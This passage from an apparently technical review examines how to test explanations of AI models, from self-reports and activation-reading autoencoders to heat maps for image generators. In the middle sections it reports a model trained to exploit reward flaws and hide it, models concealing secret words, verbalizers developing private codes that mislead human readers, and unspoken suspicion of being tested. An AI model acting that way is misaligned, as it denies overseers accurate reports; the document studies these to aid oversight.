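| Qwen3, random word | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |

Before training, the two models' explanations barely indicated whether an opinion had influenced them. Training made the explanations much more informative on familiar datasets. With Qwen3, this improvement carried over fully to new datasets, although these used the same kinds of opinion phrases. For random words, scores on new datasets stayed close to zero.

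Learning to report one kind of insertion hardly helped models report the other. Models trained on random words scored 0.057 and 0.069 on opinions, almost the same as before training. Training on opinions did not improve Qwen3's score on random words, while Llama's rose from 0.048 to 0.178. The 0.178 comes from training on opinions according to the paper's table, but from training on random words according to its text.

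The score is also easy to satisfy, because Cheah and colleagues count a mention whenever a form of the inserted word appears in the explanation. In one of their examples, inserting "tutorially" changed Llama's answer to a question about what Remy, who is giving directions in a hurry, will do next. The trained model answered that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate, but then explained that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't present the word as a reason for it, but it earned the full reward.

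Training can also change the behaviour the model is supposed to explain. Cheah and colleagues used the model's decisions before training to label which insertions were influential, and didn't update these labels. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions shifting towards the old labels rather than from better explanations.

The best evidence that gains from training can carry over to cases it didn't target comes from a narrower task. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, then tested the models on planted opinions, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.8, which judged Qwen3-8B's behaviour from the same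 conversations, answered yes in 67% and 12% of these cases, respectively. On exam questions with planted cues, the trained model still wrongly answered yes in 53% of the cases where the cue had made no difference.

The much larger Qwen3.5-397B made the opposite error. Even after training, it recognised only 11% of the cases where an opinion had mattered. Both models also improved on new investigations, including conversations from a different source, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8 without clearly beating it.

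This skill doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B itself did. This result doesn't directly contradict the small advantage reported in *A Positive Case*, because that paper tested explanations by models without this training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an effect of self-knowledge might be fragile or appear only with more training data.

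Results were weaker when the models had to name the cause themselves, as a user would want. After training on written explanations, the large model's accuracy at attributing its answers to a planted cue rose from 59% to 68%, but the small model didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because the explanations made confident but often wrong claims about the effects of specific edits.

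## Testing explanations read from a model's internal activations

Researchers who can inspect a model can read its activations instead of relying on its own account of itself. But in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers, so someone has to turn it into a statement that people can understand. Researchers can test such a statement by checking whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. They can also change the activation and check whether the output changes as the statement implies.

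### How a natural language autoencoder works

The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses the first kind of check as its training signal. Its two language models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, are both adapted from copies of the model under study. If the verbalizer describes an activation h in the text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into the activation AR(z), training adjusts both models to minimise

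loss = average of [1 − cos(AR(z), h)]

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead write the loss as the squared distance between the activations after scaling each to length 1. This squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cos), so minimizing it is the same as maximizing the cosine.

The share of variance explained measures how closely the autoencoders rebuild the original activations. It is 1 for a perfect rebuild and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

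This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even in English, so the researchers first train both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model reading the text would be thinking about. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's descriptions close to the style of those summaries.

### What a good rebuild proves

Suppose the description of the activation just before "Twelve" in the flood summary is "news report, casualty figure about to follow, because the model puts harm to people first". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the first part of such a description identifies the activation, while the "because" clause explains what it does. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. Deleting the reason, or replacing it with a false one such as "because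 the model wants to alarm the reader", could then leave the score almost unchanged. If the reason does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score by bringing the result closer to the original activation, whether or not the reason is true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general result. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "flood" and "wedding" wherever they occur, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If σ is the swap, then

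AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

The rebuilt activation and any score based on it stay the same, but a person would now read that the article is about a wedding. The same argument works for any consistent recoding of the text, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the description correctly. This does not prove that training produces such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for them by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

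However, an explanation's ordinary meaning can be false. Zhang and Turner tested this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* by training two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from normal summaries, and the other from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored how well their claims fitted the text, giving the first 7.6% and the second 0.7%. The normal autoencoder had scored 21% before the main training, so that training made its claims less accurate.

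The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of this result. An autoencoder that started from only the part of the summary about the last word still explained 67% of the variance. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every starting summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. Training can therefore remove words that carry no information about the activation, but it may keep false statements that help identify it.

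Their model was small and rather old. In Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of the text were accurate, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about details. Yet that autoencoder explained only 61% of the variance, less than theirs did. The two models differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a checker can't use the reconstruction score to estimate how many claims are true.

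### Picking the right activation out of a thousand

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a closely related method, which Chalnev developed independently and which also uses cosine distance as its training signal. To check whether the descriptions were specific, Chalnev described 1,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, rebuilt each one from its description, and found the original activation closest to the rebuilt one. It was the right activation in 95.7% of cases.

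The descriptions were much less impressive. In a story about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev then compared the descriptions with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one fact from an activation. GPT-5 answered the same yes-or-no questions using the descriptions and weights showing which parts of each description had been most informative for rebuilding the activation. The table shows accuracy for activations at the last token of each text.

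| Question about the text | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the gender of the person described? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is it about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Training on several languages raised the last figure to 78.5%, still well below the probe's. The comparison favours the probes because each answers only one question, while a description must summarise everything in 128 tokens. The gap shows that descriptions lose information, which is a different fault from stating something false.

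In an arithmetic test, the descriptions lost information that matters more for explanation. Chalnev gave the model sums with two-digit answers and read the activation just before the answer. A probe could identify the answer's first digit from this activation every time, but none of the 50 descriptions contained the right answer. Most mentioned numbers such as 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the sum was.

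A verbalizer could also make the opposite error. It is a capable language model, so if it can work out from the activation what the text was about, it might solve the problem itself and report an answer that the original model had not yet reached. Even if that answer is correct, the description would mislead readers about what the original model had computed.

### Checking one claim at a time

A description can be partly true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested claims separately. They deleted individual claims from a description and measured how much less accurately the model's activations could be rebuilt from what remained. Accuracy fell more on average when they deleted true claims than false ones, but the results were too noisy to tell whether a single claim was true. They tested only claims about the text, such as which dynasty it concerned, and not claims about the model's reasoning.

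In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, published a stricter test, which changes a claim to a false alternative instead of deleting it. For a claim c in description z,

grounding of c = score(z) − score(z with c changed)

The score is the cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect rebuild. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold. For the flood summary, a checker might change "casualty figure" to "rainfall figure" and see whether the score drops by more than the threshold.

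Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims in descriptions generated by a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 overall, but only about 2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). The score came mainly from the general topic, and most of the details made no measurable difference.

The 2% is a lower bound, not the share of claims that are true. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. Changing one claim at a time can also miss a claim that the description repeats, just as leave-one-out can miss a repeated fact in an article.

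A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the autoencoders developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained on these descriptions, the share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. A checker can use this swap to find codes without knowing the facts.

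Dingeto first tried to repair the problem by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up because the verbalizer merged and repackaged its sentences, while the separate claim-by-claim test showed no improvement. The repair that worked was to train the model under study. It adds small predictors that read chosen facts from an activation, and trains the model to keep those facts readable:

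loss = language-modelling loss + w × loss of the predictors

New verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time on the artificial stories. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%. A new probe was more reliable than the descriptions. Given one true and one false claim, it rated the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training.

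Researchers using this approach need access to the model's training and must decide in advance which facts will matter. The approach also shows only that the model stores a fact, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activation that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Telling a true account from a close false one

A person reading a description usually wants to decide whether something is true of the model. In October 2026 Denamganaï tested this directly, using released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B:

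1. A language model read a conversation and wrote a short true account of one aspect of it.
2. It made up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright".
3. A judge, usually another language model, read the autoencoder's description of one activation and tried to pick out the true account.
4. The judge repeated the task with a description from a different conversation, to show how far it could get by guessing from the accounts alone.

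The result is a normalised gain, like the one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, with the score from the fourth step as the baseline.

For Qwen, the true account ranked above 61.5% of its rivals when the judge read the right description and 56.3% when it read the wrong one, which is 12% of the possible improvement. For Gemma, the figure was about 25%, and for a judge that read the conversation itself, it was 99.7%. The descriptions were much more useful for telling conversations apart. For Qwen, the right account ranked above 85.7% of its rivals when those were true accounts of other conversations.

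Private codes between a verbalizer and its reconstructor don't explain the poor result. Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, yet it used that verbalizer's descriptions to separate true accounts from false ones as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor seemed to share some conventions, but they failed the test too.

The missing details may never have been in the activation. Each description covered a single activation near the end of the conversation, and a probe on that activation also had little success. The near-perfect score for reading the conversation was partly guaranteed, because Denamganaï had kept only false accounts that a judge could reject by reading it.

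A second experiment avoids both problems. The two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, as in the tests of chain of thought. If a model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present, the hint had caused that choice. In the control cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of prompt look alike, so reading the conversation isn't enough to tell whether the hint caused the answer.

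Probes could partly distinguish them. Given one case of each kind, a probe ranked the two correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But none of the descriptions, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint, and no judge reading them gained more than 8%. This is strong evidence that the descriptions left out information the activations contained about the cause of the answer, though only for two fairly small models and one position in the text.

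### Auditing tasks with known answers

Descriptions can still be useful to someone investigating a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigating the model traced its behavior to this training more often when they could use an autoencoder, and sometimes did so without seeing any of the training data. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model and may have already contained information about the flaws, so the agents' success doesn't prove that the verbalizer read this information from the activation.

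*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) presents a wider set of tasks for Qwen3-8B. Some concern facts that the model seems to encode but reports inaccurately, such as a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. The verbalizer may have done some of the inference, but its only input was the activations.

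Other tasks involve finding out whether a hint caused a wrong answer, guessing a secret word that a model has learned to conceal, and naming a concept that the researchers have added to the activations. The researchers followed these scores through 500 training steps in 12 runs. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that:

- The scores for secret words and added concepts kept rising for most of the training.
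- The scores for hints and bloggers' ages stayed flat.
- The scores for book periods and for naming the method behind a maths answer fell, although the rebuild was still improving.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training pushes out information that is useful to an investigator but contributes little to reconstruction. This is the practical consequence of the gap that Šekrst and Geld describe. Choosing the autoencoder with the best reconstruction score could therefore give an investigator a worse tool.

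One of their explanations for the flat hint score is that activations hold little information about what a model would have done differently. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting the effects of prompt edits. Denamganaï, however, did find such information using probes. The two hint tests used different models and prompts, so both results could be right.

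Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and from earlier positions in the text, and for the last 50 training steps they had a language model judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. The reward also covers only claims that the judge can check against the text, so it doesn't directly train the verbalizer to be truthful about the reasoning of the model being explained.

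### Checking by intervention

The second kind of check changes the model's internal state. It is the standard test for attribution graphs, which map how a model's features contributed to one another and to the output for a single prompt. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers have linked to a concept, such as Texas. Researchers find features by training a substitute model that imitates the original but has parts they can interpret.

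The graph is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. Šekrst and Geld discuss an example from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a Texas feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". Such a specific effect is evidence that the Texas feature played a part in the original answer.

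The same study looked at how the model writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next one. Changing this feature changed the line that the model wrote. This shows that the model was already representing a possible ending and that the ending influenced the line, rather than the model choosing its rhyme only when it reached the last word.

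By itself, the intervention doesn't show how the model found the rhyme, why it preferred that word to others, or how the plan shaped the words in between. It also doesn't show that the model plans every couplet. The features come from the substitute model, which may differ from the original. Because the researchers observe the effect in the original, predictions from a badly wrong substitute would tend to fail, but Šekrst and Geld point out that this only reduces the problem. Each graph also takes a lot of human work.

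Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an autoencoder's description in a similar way, by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in it. In Claude Opus 4.6, replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect. "Rabbit" disappeared from the endings only when they added a change at least half as large as the activation itself. In Claude Haiku 3.5, replacement consistently produced "mouse", but only with an autoencoder trained at the layer where the 2025 study had located the planning. An intervention may therefore fail because the checker chose the wrong layer.

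Such a test covers only the part of the description that the checker edits. The description of the rhyme also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. The success of the "mouse" edit does not support the claim about the heading.

The "mouse" edit might also have worked by making the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit contained no number. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but hidden instructions implied a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

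They interpret the result as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld interpret it more weakly, suggesting that the added difference acts like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that this internal state can affect the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

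The same uncertainty affects one of the main uses of these tools, which is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 activations from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests, including seven on which the model never voiced suspicion. The rate tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they strengthened or weakened an internal pattern associated with being tested.

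Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or exam-style formatting would respond in the same way. One comparison group, made up of 50 ordinary coding sessions, gives this objection some support. The method flagged two of them, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions probably reflected the subject of those conversations rather than a suspicion that the conversation was a test.

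## Testing explanations of generated images

The most common explanation of a generated picture is a heat map for each word of the prompt, which marks the parts of the picture the word supposedly affected. For the prompt "a fox in the snow, woodblock print", the map for "fox" should cover the animal. Such a map is harder to check than a score for a sentence, because the check has to establish where the word had an effect as well as whether it had one.

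### From cross-attention to a heat map

Most text-to-image diffusion models take in the prompt through cross-attention. At each denoising step, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, q, for every position in the unfinished picture, and a list called a key, k, for every token in the prompt. The weight of token w at position (x, y) is

A_w(x, y) = exp(q(x, y) · k_w / √d) / Σ_v exp(q(x, y) · k_v / √d)

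where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the tokens in the prompt. The weights at each position add up to 1, and they set how much information each token passes to that position.

The network repeats this in many layers, and each layer has several attention heads that compute their own weights. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, enlarge these grids of weights to the size of the picture and add them up over heads, layers and steps. The total is the word's heat map, and the method is called DAAM. To get a sharp region, DAAM keeps the positions whose total is at least a set fraction of the word's own highest total, such as 0.4. Because the cutoff is relative, every word gets a highlighted region, even a comma that received very little attention anywhere.

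Tang and colleagues chose attention partly because the alternatives were impractical. Using gradients would need a separate calculation for every pixel at every step, and changing the input even slightly gave very different pictures in their pilot experiments. This sensitivity to small changes also affects anyone who tries to test a heat map.

### What agreement with an outline shows

Tang and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from 100 ordinary captions and from 100 captions with the nouns swapped. They traced each object by hand and compared the outline with the map DAAM produced for its noun. The score is the area the map and the outline share, divided by the area that either covers. For common objects, DAAM scored 64.8% on the ordinary captions and 60.8% on the swapped ones. On the ordinary captions, highlighting the whole picture would score 20.4%, and the best other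 method not trained on human outlines scored 35.8%.

Words such as "running" and "blue" have no outline to trace, so to test other kinds of words, 50 people rated the maps on a five-point scale. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to 4, or "good", while those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". The analysis left out any word that a rater found too abstract, such as "the". Tang and colleagues say they meant this study to demonstrate plausibility, which is all that such ratings can demonstrate. In their conclusion, however, they say that the two evaluations prove the method correct.

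A word's map can match an object's outline even if the word didn't put the object there. A related method called OVAM, which *BiasMap* (2025) uses to study social bias, can draw a map for a concept that isn't in the prompt, such as "tail" for the fox picture. The absent word can't have caused any pixels, but its map might still fit the tail very well, because the match depends on what the network has drawn at each position.

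An object's outline can also be the wrong standard for judging a map. In a picture of "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. Tang and colleagues then held the layout fixed and replaced "rusty" with other adjectives. With "metallic" the shed turned grey along with the shovel, and with "wooden" both turned wooden. The adjective did affect the background, so the broad map was right, although it would have scored poorly against the shovel's outline. This is one of three such examples in the paper, and they are the closest it comes to a causal test of a map.

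### Choosing among the attention heads

DAAM weights every attention head equally. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) ranked the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by how strongly they respond to a concept, then averaged the maps from only the highest-ranked heads. They tested this on 100 pictures of ten kinds of animal, comparing the results with outlines drawn by another model. The table gives the overlap with those outlines at a cutoff of 0.4, where DAAM does best.

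| Heads included | Overlap |
|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.754 |
| 20 most relevant to animals | 0.700 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.777 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.741 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.617 |

The improvement over DAAM is small and limited to matching outlines. At this cutoff, it appears only with 30 heads, a number the researchers chose using the same pictures.

In one example from the paper, the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" produced a picture with both a rodent and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the heads most relevant to animals highlighted the rodent, the heads most relevant to electronics highlighted the computer mouse, and DAAM highlighted both. One word can therefore have several maps for the same picture, so a checker has to know which heads went into a map before testing it.

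Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, split the maps by denoising step instead, so viewers can see when attention to a word settles on one area. They say that attention is not a complete account of the mechanism, and warn that viewers may take the maps as proof of cause.

### Removing a word and keeping the seed

The simplest causal test is to remove a word from the prompt and regenerate the image from the same seed. In a diffusion model, both runs then start from the same noise, so different noise can't explain any difference between the images. One seed is not enough, because a word may affect the image with some starting noise but not with others.

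Here is an invented example. A checker generates 20 pictures, each from a different seed, with the prompt "a red car parked by a lake", then repeats the 20 runs without the word "red". The car is red in 18 pictures with the word and in 4 without it:

effect of "red" = 18/20 − 4/20 = 0.70

Removing a neutral word, "parked", changes whether the car is red in only 1 of the 20 pictures. Any edit to a prompt may change the picture a little, so this comparison serves as a baseline, like the random baseline in tests on text. With 20 seeds, the margin of error on the 0.70 is about ±0.2, so the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

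The checker has now shown that the word "red" makes the car red much more often. They have learned nothing about the heat map, because the effect would still be 0.70 if the map for "red" had highlighted the lake.

To test the map, the checker has to predict where the image will change, for example that the highlighted area will change more than other areas of the same size. But removing "red" might also move the car from the left of the picture to the right. Pixels would then change both where the car was and where it is now, so much of the change would fall outside the highlighted area even if the map was accurate. A bad map can also pass the test. If the map for "parked" happened to cover the car, and removing "parked" moved the car, the highlighted pixels would change a great deal.

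Both ways around this problem have drawbacks. The checker can find the car in each picture and compare its colour wherever it appears, but this no longer tests the heat map's position. The checker can instead hold the layout fixed by reusing the first run's attention weights in the second, as Tang and colleagues did in the shovel example. However, the heat map is made from those weights, so the test is not independent of the explanation. Reusing them also produces a picture that the model would not have made on its own.

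A more direct test would block the attention to "red" only inside the highlighted area, then only in an equally large area elsewhere, and count how often each change removes the red. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report such a test.

*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) comes somewhat closer to linking attention maps with effects. It changes the prompt partway through denoising to insert a concept, and measures how often the concept appears in the picture. When the concept was inserted at a point where insertion usually succeeded, the attention map for the new word tended to be clearer and more focused. This was a visual comparison of selected examples, and it has an obvious alternative explanation. If the object never appears, the map has no object to highlight, whatever caused the failure.

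### Generating from part of the encoded prompt

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, tested what each token of the prompt contributes once the text encoder has turned it into numbers:

1. Encode the full prompt.
2. Keep the encoded tokens under test, and replace all the others with the encoding of meaningless filler tokens.
3. Generate a picture from the result.
4. Ask a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, whether the object in question is there.

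The main experiments used the model FLUX-schnell and 3,891 words and phrases from 1,053 prompts. For 89% of these items, at least one token could produce the object by itself. For example, "pelican" splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. In items with two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens could not produce the object alone.

Removing those tokens did little harm. In a test on 339 prompts, about 98% of the pictures that had matched the prompt still did, and the overall share of matching pictures rose from 83.5% to 87.0%. DAAM would produce a map for "pe" just as it would for "lic", so a map doesn't show that the model needed the token.

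An encoded token can also carry the meaning of a different word. When the prompt was "a pool by a table", an image generated from the encoded token "pool" alone showed a pool table. Information from one item appeared in another in 11% of the pairs Kaplan and colleagues tested. A heat map for "pool" would correctly show where that token's information went, but a reader would wrongly assume the information was about swimming.

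They tested this explanation by correcting the suspected fault in the encoding. They collected 110 unambiguous prompts that an image model had nonetheless misinterpreted, such as bats flying around a baseball stadium. For each prompt, they encoded the misinterpreted word with only its closest modifiers and put the result back into the full prompt. The rate of misinterpretation fell from 94% to 14% on FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% on the related model FLUX-dev. This is strong evidence that the encoder caused most of these errors.

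The main test shows that a token is sufficient, but not that the word was necessary. The token "lic" already reflects the rest of the prompt when the checker isolates it, and a prompt made almost entirely of filler is unusual input for the model. The pattern also varies between models. SDXL-Turbo's encoder gathers most of the meaning in one special summary token, so testing its other tokens one at a time reveals much less.

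### Restoring part of a corrupted run

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, asked which layers of Stable Diffusion carry a given property, such as an artist's style. They compared three runs. The first was normal. In the second, they added noise to the encoding of the key words, such as "Van Gogh", so the picture no longer matched the prompt. In the third, they added the same noise but copied one layer's activations from the normal run at every step. If the property came back, they counted that layer as causal.

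The causal layers in the 70-layer denoising network were widely scattered and differed between properties. The network's first self-attention layer, where positions in the picture exchange information, restored style but not objects, actions or colours. The text encoder had only one causal location, its first self-attention layer at the last token of the key words.

When cross-attention layers were restored one at a time, they were mostly not causal, except for actions. Together they must still matter, because the prompt enters Stable Diffusion's denoising network through them. If many of them each deliver part of the information, restoring any single one will not bring the style back. The result does show that a map based only on cross-attention, such as DAAM's, leaves out much of what happens to a word's information after it enters the network.

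The researchers also used their findings to edit the model. Changing the one causal layer in the text encoder removed styles and objects and updated outdated facts, while the same edit in other layers did not. The explanation therefore predicted the result of a new kind of change, which is better evidence than the restoration test alone.

### Pictures generated one token at a time

Some newer image generators work like language models, producing a picture as a sequence of visual tokens. Janus-Pro, for example, generates 576 tokens in a 24-by-24 grid, row by row from the top. A fixed seed gives less control over these models than over diffusion models, because changing one token alters the probabilities of all later tokens.

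In *LOCUS*, Huang (2026) studied when Janus-Pro determines each property of a picture. Huang ran the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". Huang then copied the model's internal states over a stretch of the sequence from one run into the other, and counted how often the property changed to match the run the states came from.

Copying the states of the first 48 to 84 tokens flipped the number of objects or their position in half of the cases. Flipping colour, size or material as often took 163 to 232 tokens. Huang compared two stretches of 144 tokens to check that location mattered as well as length.

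| Property | First 144 tokens | Next 144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and size | 29% flipped | 58% flipped |
| Number and position | 62% flipped | 52% flipped |

The difference between the two patterns is 39 points, but with only 10 to 12 pairs per property, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 78. A test on 38 new objects supports the colour result. Copying the stretch identified earlier flipped 34% of them, while copying an equally long stretch near the end flipped none.

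Huang's results also suggest caution about explanations based on a model's internal states. A simple classifier could identify an object's colour from these states 67% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But when Huang pushed the early states towards a different colour from the one in the prompt, the object's colour changed in only 27% of trials, no more than with a push in a random direction. The same push across the whole sequence worked nearly every time. So the statement "the model has already represented the car as red" can be true of the early states even though changing them usually doesn't change the car's colour.

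Huang then used the measurements to repair pictures that didn't match their prompts, adjusting only the tokens where the faulty property could still change. This raised accuracy on a set of difficult prompts from 24.6% to 46.8%. Adjusting the same number of late tokens gave 23.2%, while always adjusting the first tokens gave 43.6%. The late-token result strongly supports the claim that location matters. The advantage over adjusting the first tokens is much less certain, since 55 prompts succeeded only with the measured locations and 46 only with the first tokens.

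### Explaining an edit to a picture

Image editors take a photograph and an instruction, such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, proposes a method called gSMILE that scores each word of the instruction without access to the model's internals. It generates edited pictures from many altered versions of the instruction and measures how far each result moves from the original result. It then fits a weighted sum, choosing the word scores θ and a constant θ₀ to minimise

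Σ_j w_j · (Δ_j − θ₀ − θ · z_j)²

Here z_j records which words version j contains, Δ_j is the change in the picture, and w_j is larger for versions closer in meaning to the original instruction. gSMILE closely resembles ContextCite, but it measures the distance between pictures instead of the probability of a text. In one example with the editor Instruct-Pix2Pix, versions that kept the word "snowing" gave snowy scenes and versions without it did not.

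An editing task makes such comparisons easier because the edited image usually has the same layout as the original photograph. But a single distance between images combines every kind of change. A word that darkens the sky and a word that adds snow could get the same score, and the user couldn't tell from the scores which change each word made.

Dehghani grades the explanations in several ways. Fidelity measures how well the weighted sum predicts the editor's behaviour on altered instructions, so it tests the effect of deleting words. Accuracy compares the scores with attributions chosen in advance as correct, so it partly measures agreement with human expectations. Stability measures whether the scores stay similar after slight rewording, and consistency measures whether they stay similar on repeated runs. A method can be perfectly consistent but unfaithful, for example if it always gives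 the highest score to the last word of the instruction.

### Scoring the pictures

All these tests need a scalarizer for pictures, and each of the usual choices makes its own kind of error.

**CLIP similarity** measures how close a picture and a caption are in the space where the CLIP model places both. It is easy to compute but has no natural threshold, so Basu and colleagues had people judge restored pictures for ten prompts per property, then used those judgements to set the cutoff for everything else. A picture can also score well for the wrong reason. A plain red frame passes a check for "red", so Huang counted a colour change only if the new picture still resembled the original.

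A similarity score also depends on which caption the checker compares the picture with. In an example from the research toolkit *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to add spectacles to "a photo of Jack Sparrow" by changing different parts of the network. The change that worked best had the lowest CLIP score, 0.25 compared with 0.32 for the original picture. One likely reason is that the prompt didn't mention spectacles. Alongside CLIP scores, the toolkit reports how much the picture changed, and it records the seeds so that others can repeat the run.

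**A vision-language model** can answer more specific questions, such as "Is there a pelican in this picture?" Kaplan and colleagues compared their model's answers with human judgements on 100 cases. It was right 92.7% of the time about whether an object was present, but only 81.0% of the time about whether information had passed between items. They found such a transfer in 11% of pairs, but this is a rough estimate because the model's error rate on that question was higher, at 19%.

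Random errors of this kind usually hide effects. If a judge is equally likely to miss a red car and to report one that isn't there, the measured effect is

measured effect = (2 × accuracy − 1) × true effect

A true effect of 0.70 would then appear as 0.60 with a judge that is right 92.7% of the time, and as 0.43 with one that is right 81% of the time. Errors that depend on the edit are more dangerous, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. For example, a judge that has seen the prompt might wrongly report a red car because the prompt mentions one.

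Judges can also agree on a ranking but give different scores. On the same pictures, the accuracy of Huang's repair method was 46.8% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 58.2% with Qwen3.5-9B, but both ranked it above every alternative stretch of tokens. As with the observers in tests of self-explanations, scores from different judges can't be compared directly.

**Object detectors** find, count and locate objects, so they suit questions about number and position. They work poorly on kinds of object they weren't trained on. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Mask R-CNN, which was trained to outline 80 kinds of object, scored 82.9% on those kinds but 32.1% on all the nouns in the captions. If a checker used it to count foxes in a woodblock-print style, the count might therefore depend on how well the model recognises woodblock prints.

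### Generators that write their reasoning first

Many recent image generators write out what a picture should contain before they draw it. Anyone who reads that text as an explanation of the picture needs to know whether the generator based the picture on it.

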